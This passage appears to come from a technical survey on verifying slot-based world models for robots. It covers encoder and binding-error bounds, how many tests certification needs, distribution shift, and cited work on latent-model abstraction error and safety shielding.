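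$$\lVert g(f(\alpha(w))) - \varphi(w)\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in the operating range.}$$

This is hard to establish because $w$ includes the lighting, the background and everything else that affects the image. Suppose a patterned wall makes the encoder place the glass at 73 cm. A robot that aims to stop the mug 10 cm short of the glass will then push the mug towards 63 cm. That is only 7 cm from where the glass really is, and the mug will hit the glass.

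Most of these errors accumulate, along with the model's ordinary prediction errors. If a step never magnifies existing errors, the error in an object's position after $T$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon + T(\rho + \lambda + \delta + \eta),$$

where $\rho$, $\lambda$, $\delta$ and $\eta$ bound what rounding, leakage, omitted influences and prediction errors add in one step. With a margin of 2 cm between two objects, each position can be off by less than 1 cm. An encoder error of 0.5 cm therefore leaves less than half a millimetre per step for the other four together. If each step magnified errors by 20%, the encoder error alone would grow to 3.1 cm.

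### Binding errors over a hundred steps

A swap doesn't fit into this sum, because it changes an object's recorded position by the whole distance between two objects. A verifier can only limit how probable it is. Suppose each slot has a 0.1% chance per step of binding to the wrong object, independently of everything else. Ten objects over 100 steps give 1,000 opportunities, so the chance of at least one error is

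$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

Holding the total to 1% requires an error rate of about $10^{-5}$. This rate suffices even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate chances, here $1{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 1\%$. Current models are far from this rate. Even iSEE, which was built to keep hidden objects in their slots, lost the object after 14% of occlusions with a static camera.

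Demonstrating such a low rate takes many tests. If the true rate is $p$, then $N$ independent tests all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $p$, testers need this probability to be at most 5%:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

At $p = 10^{-5}$, that means about 300,000 tests without a failure. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 474,000.

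Successive frames of a video are not independent tests, since a slot that has held a mug for fifty frames will probably hold it in the next, so it is better to count whole episodes. If 299 independent episodes, each with ten objects and 100 steps, contain no binding error, testers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of episodes contain one. The test covers 299,000 object-steps, and errors within an episode can depend on one another in any way. But a 1% failure rate is lenient, and to show with the same confidence that at most one episode in a million contains an error, testers would need about three million independent episodes without one.

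These figures apply only to the distribution of scenes the testers sampled. Suppose two identical mugs cross in one test out of 100,000, and their slots swap in half of those crossings. The overall error rate is then five in a million, which meets the target, and the model has a 22% chance of passing all 300,000 tests. In a café where identical mugs cross in one step out of 100, the error rate would be 0.5%, or 500 times the target.

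A planner can cause such a shift by itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (February 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot may find a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward, and its world model may predict that the route is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there. Tests in the corridor provide no evidence about the shortcut. The paper argues that current estimates of abstraction error have the same weakness, because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. It proposes updating the estimates as the agent collects data and having the verifier mark unfamiliar routes as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and contains no new theorem or experiment.

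### Measured abstraction error

Two arXiv searches found no formal verification of a slot-based world model, though they did not cover work published only elsewhere. The closest work verifies either learned models with undivided latent states or models with hand-specified objects.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, replace a continuous environment with a finite latent model and measure how much the two differ. Let $\phi$ map each real state to a latent one. The transition loss $L_P$ compares the real environment's distribution over the next latent state with the latent model's. It uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, averaged over the states that the policy visits. If $V$ is the discounted probability of an event such as reaching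 a goal without a collision, and $\bar V$ is the same probability in the latent model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big|V(s) - \bar V(\phi(s))\big| \le \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

To estimate the loss, they run the policy and look up the probability the latent model gave to each latent state that followed. The estimate is 1 minus the average of these probabilities, which is too high whenever the environment is random. For a fair coin, a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimated loss is 0.5 although the true loss is zero.

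*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improves the method and uses it to learn latent models for five standard control tasks. The last column below gives the formula's value for each measured loss, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Task | Numbers in the real state | Latent states | Measured loss | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 |
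| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds gives any information. For example, the verifier calculated a discounted failure probability of 3.2% for CartPole, but that figure guarantees nothing useful about the real task. A bound of 0.01 would require a measured loss of about 0.0001. Even then, the bound would be an average over visited states, so it might not cover a rare collision.

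Slots could make the loss easier to analyse. The loss can be estimated from the transitions that occur, without listing the joint states. If the model predicts each object's next value independently, the estimated joint loss is also at most the sum of the objects' separate losses. With ten objects at 0.001 each, the joint loss is at most 0.01. This is the additive growth that factoring is meant to provide, but the resulting bound on the gap is still 0.99.

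When objects collide, their next values are no longer independent, so a slot model would have to represent the dependence between them. Delgrange and colleagues allow such dependence by conditioning each bit of the next latent state on the bits before it in that state.

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to composing learned models. It divides a grid world with moving obstacles into rooms, trains latent models and policies for each room, and uses a synthesis algorithm to choose exits. The planner's model has one state for each direction of entry into a room and one for failure, so each new doorway adds to the model's size instead of multiplying it. This works because the agent is in only one room at a time. Objects on a table are all present at once, so the number of joint states is still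 the product of the number of states for each object.

The guarantee again limits the gap between the probability of success in the latent model and in the real environment. For a single policy, estimating the bound on the average gap to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 150 million steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. All three papers assume that the encoder preserves the safety labels perfectly. They meet this assumption by copying true labels such as "collision" into the latent state, which a robot with only a camera cannot do. *Deep SPI* (2025) uses similar losses to guarantee that policy updates improve performance, but leaves the use of synthesis or shielding for safety to future work.

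### Worst cases in undivided latent spaces

Some researchers look for the worst case instead of an average. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, simulate a quadrotor that carries a load on a rod, and both bodies must pass through a gate without touching it. An encoder compresses the system's 16 state variables to eight latent ones. The method starts from a box containing every state that the sensor readings allow, and computes a set guaranteed to contain all their encodings. For a linear safety score $h(z) = w^\top z + b$, the lowest score in the set is

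$$w^\top c + b - \sum_j |w^\top g_j|,$$

where $c$ is the set's centre and the vectors $g_j$ are the directions in which it extends. With this check, the quadrotor passed safely in all five trials. When the controller checked only the centre, it passed safely in one. In 4.1% of evaluations, the centre appeared safe but some point in the set did not.

The encoding step is sound, but the latent dynamics are too inaccurate for a guarantee. The largest one-step prediction error in 547 test steps was 2.46, which made the margins for all three safety scores negative. Wu and colleagues therefore acknowledge that they have not achieved certified transfer to the original system. Even positive margins would have relied on the largest error in a sample, and errors elsewhere could be larger. The controller allows for prediction errors only up to the 99.5th percentile of those measured, so it leaves out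 the largest 0.5%.

In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) start from camera images and use DreamerV3 as the world model. Before each action, a shield samples possible futures from the model and switches to a cautious backup policy if too many are unsafe. They prove that enough samples give the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps to within $\varepsilon$, with high confidence, provided that the KL divergence between the true and predicted next-state distributions is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$ at every state. For 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, about 3,000 samples are enough for 95% confidence, but the divergence must not exceed 0.000003 at any state.

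Goodall and Belardinelli call this condition quite strong and say it may hold only after an agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space. In one Safety Gym task, their best version committed about 9,400 safety violations in a million training frames, compared with 25,000 for a safety-trained DreamerV3. *V-MORALS* (2026) also works from images and estimates which starting points lead to the same long-term outcome. None of these systems divides its latent state into objects.

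### Physical units and hand-written objects

Even a perfectly identified slot can store a position in arbitrary units. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) avoids this problem by tying latent values to physical quantities. The model learns from images paired with rough estimates of the state, such as a range of positions from a GPS sensor. Its dynamics follow known equations with unknown parameters, such as mass or friction. On Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and a small self-driving car, it tracked physical quantities better than models trained on data alone. Someone verifying such a model could write a constraint in centimetres.

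The result is a measured accuracy without a formal bound, and the rough estimates may limit that accuracy. If they only place an object within an interval covering 10% of a one-metre shelf, the object can be 5 cm from the middle of the interval, which is more than the margin in the mug example. Mao and colleagues mention formal verification as a possible use but do not attempt it. They also consider object-centric decompositions hard to obtain reliably from real systems.

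Guarantees about separate objects are strongest when people write the objects' rules themselves. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer, in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, released a tool that turns the definition of a grid world into a formal model. The grid can include slippery tiles and a moving adversary. For every action $a$ in every state $s$, the tool calculates

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s'),$$

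where $r(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s'$. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones.

With a threshold of zero, an agent that starts where a risk-free action exists will never reach an unsafe state in the model, whatever the adversary does. With a threshold above zero, the agent's total risk can exceed the threshold, because the threshold limits each choice separately and assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards. For example, an agent that takes a new 1% risk in each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of failing.

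In these grid worlds, the model matches the environment by construction, so there is no perception error. For other environments, users must write a function that translates observations into the model's states. In a kitchen, a slot encoder could do this, but verification would again require bounds on binding errors, leakage and encoder error. The tool also lists every joint state, which limits it to small state spaces.

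A robot could check some of the conditions while it is operating. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes that a world model pass its predictions and unresolved assumptions to a separate safety filter, which can change or reject an action. The filter could compare the number of occupied slots with an independent detector's object count, or stop the arm when two objects come close enough for their slots to merge. An omitted influence is harder to catch in time because it may not show until the glass is already moving.
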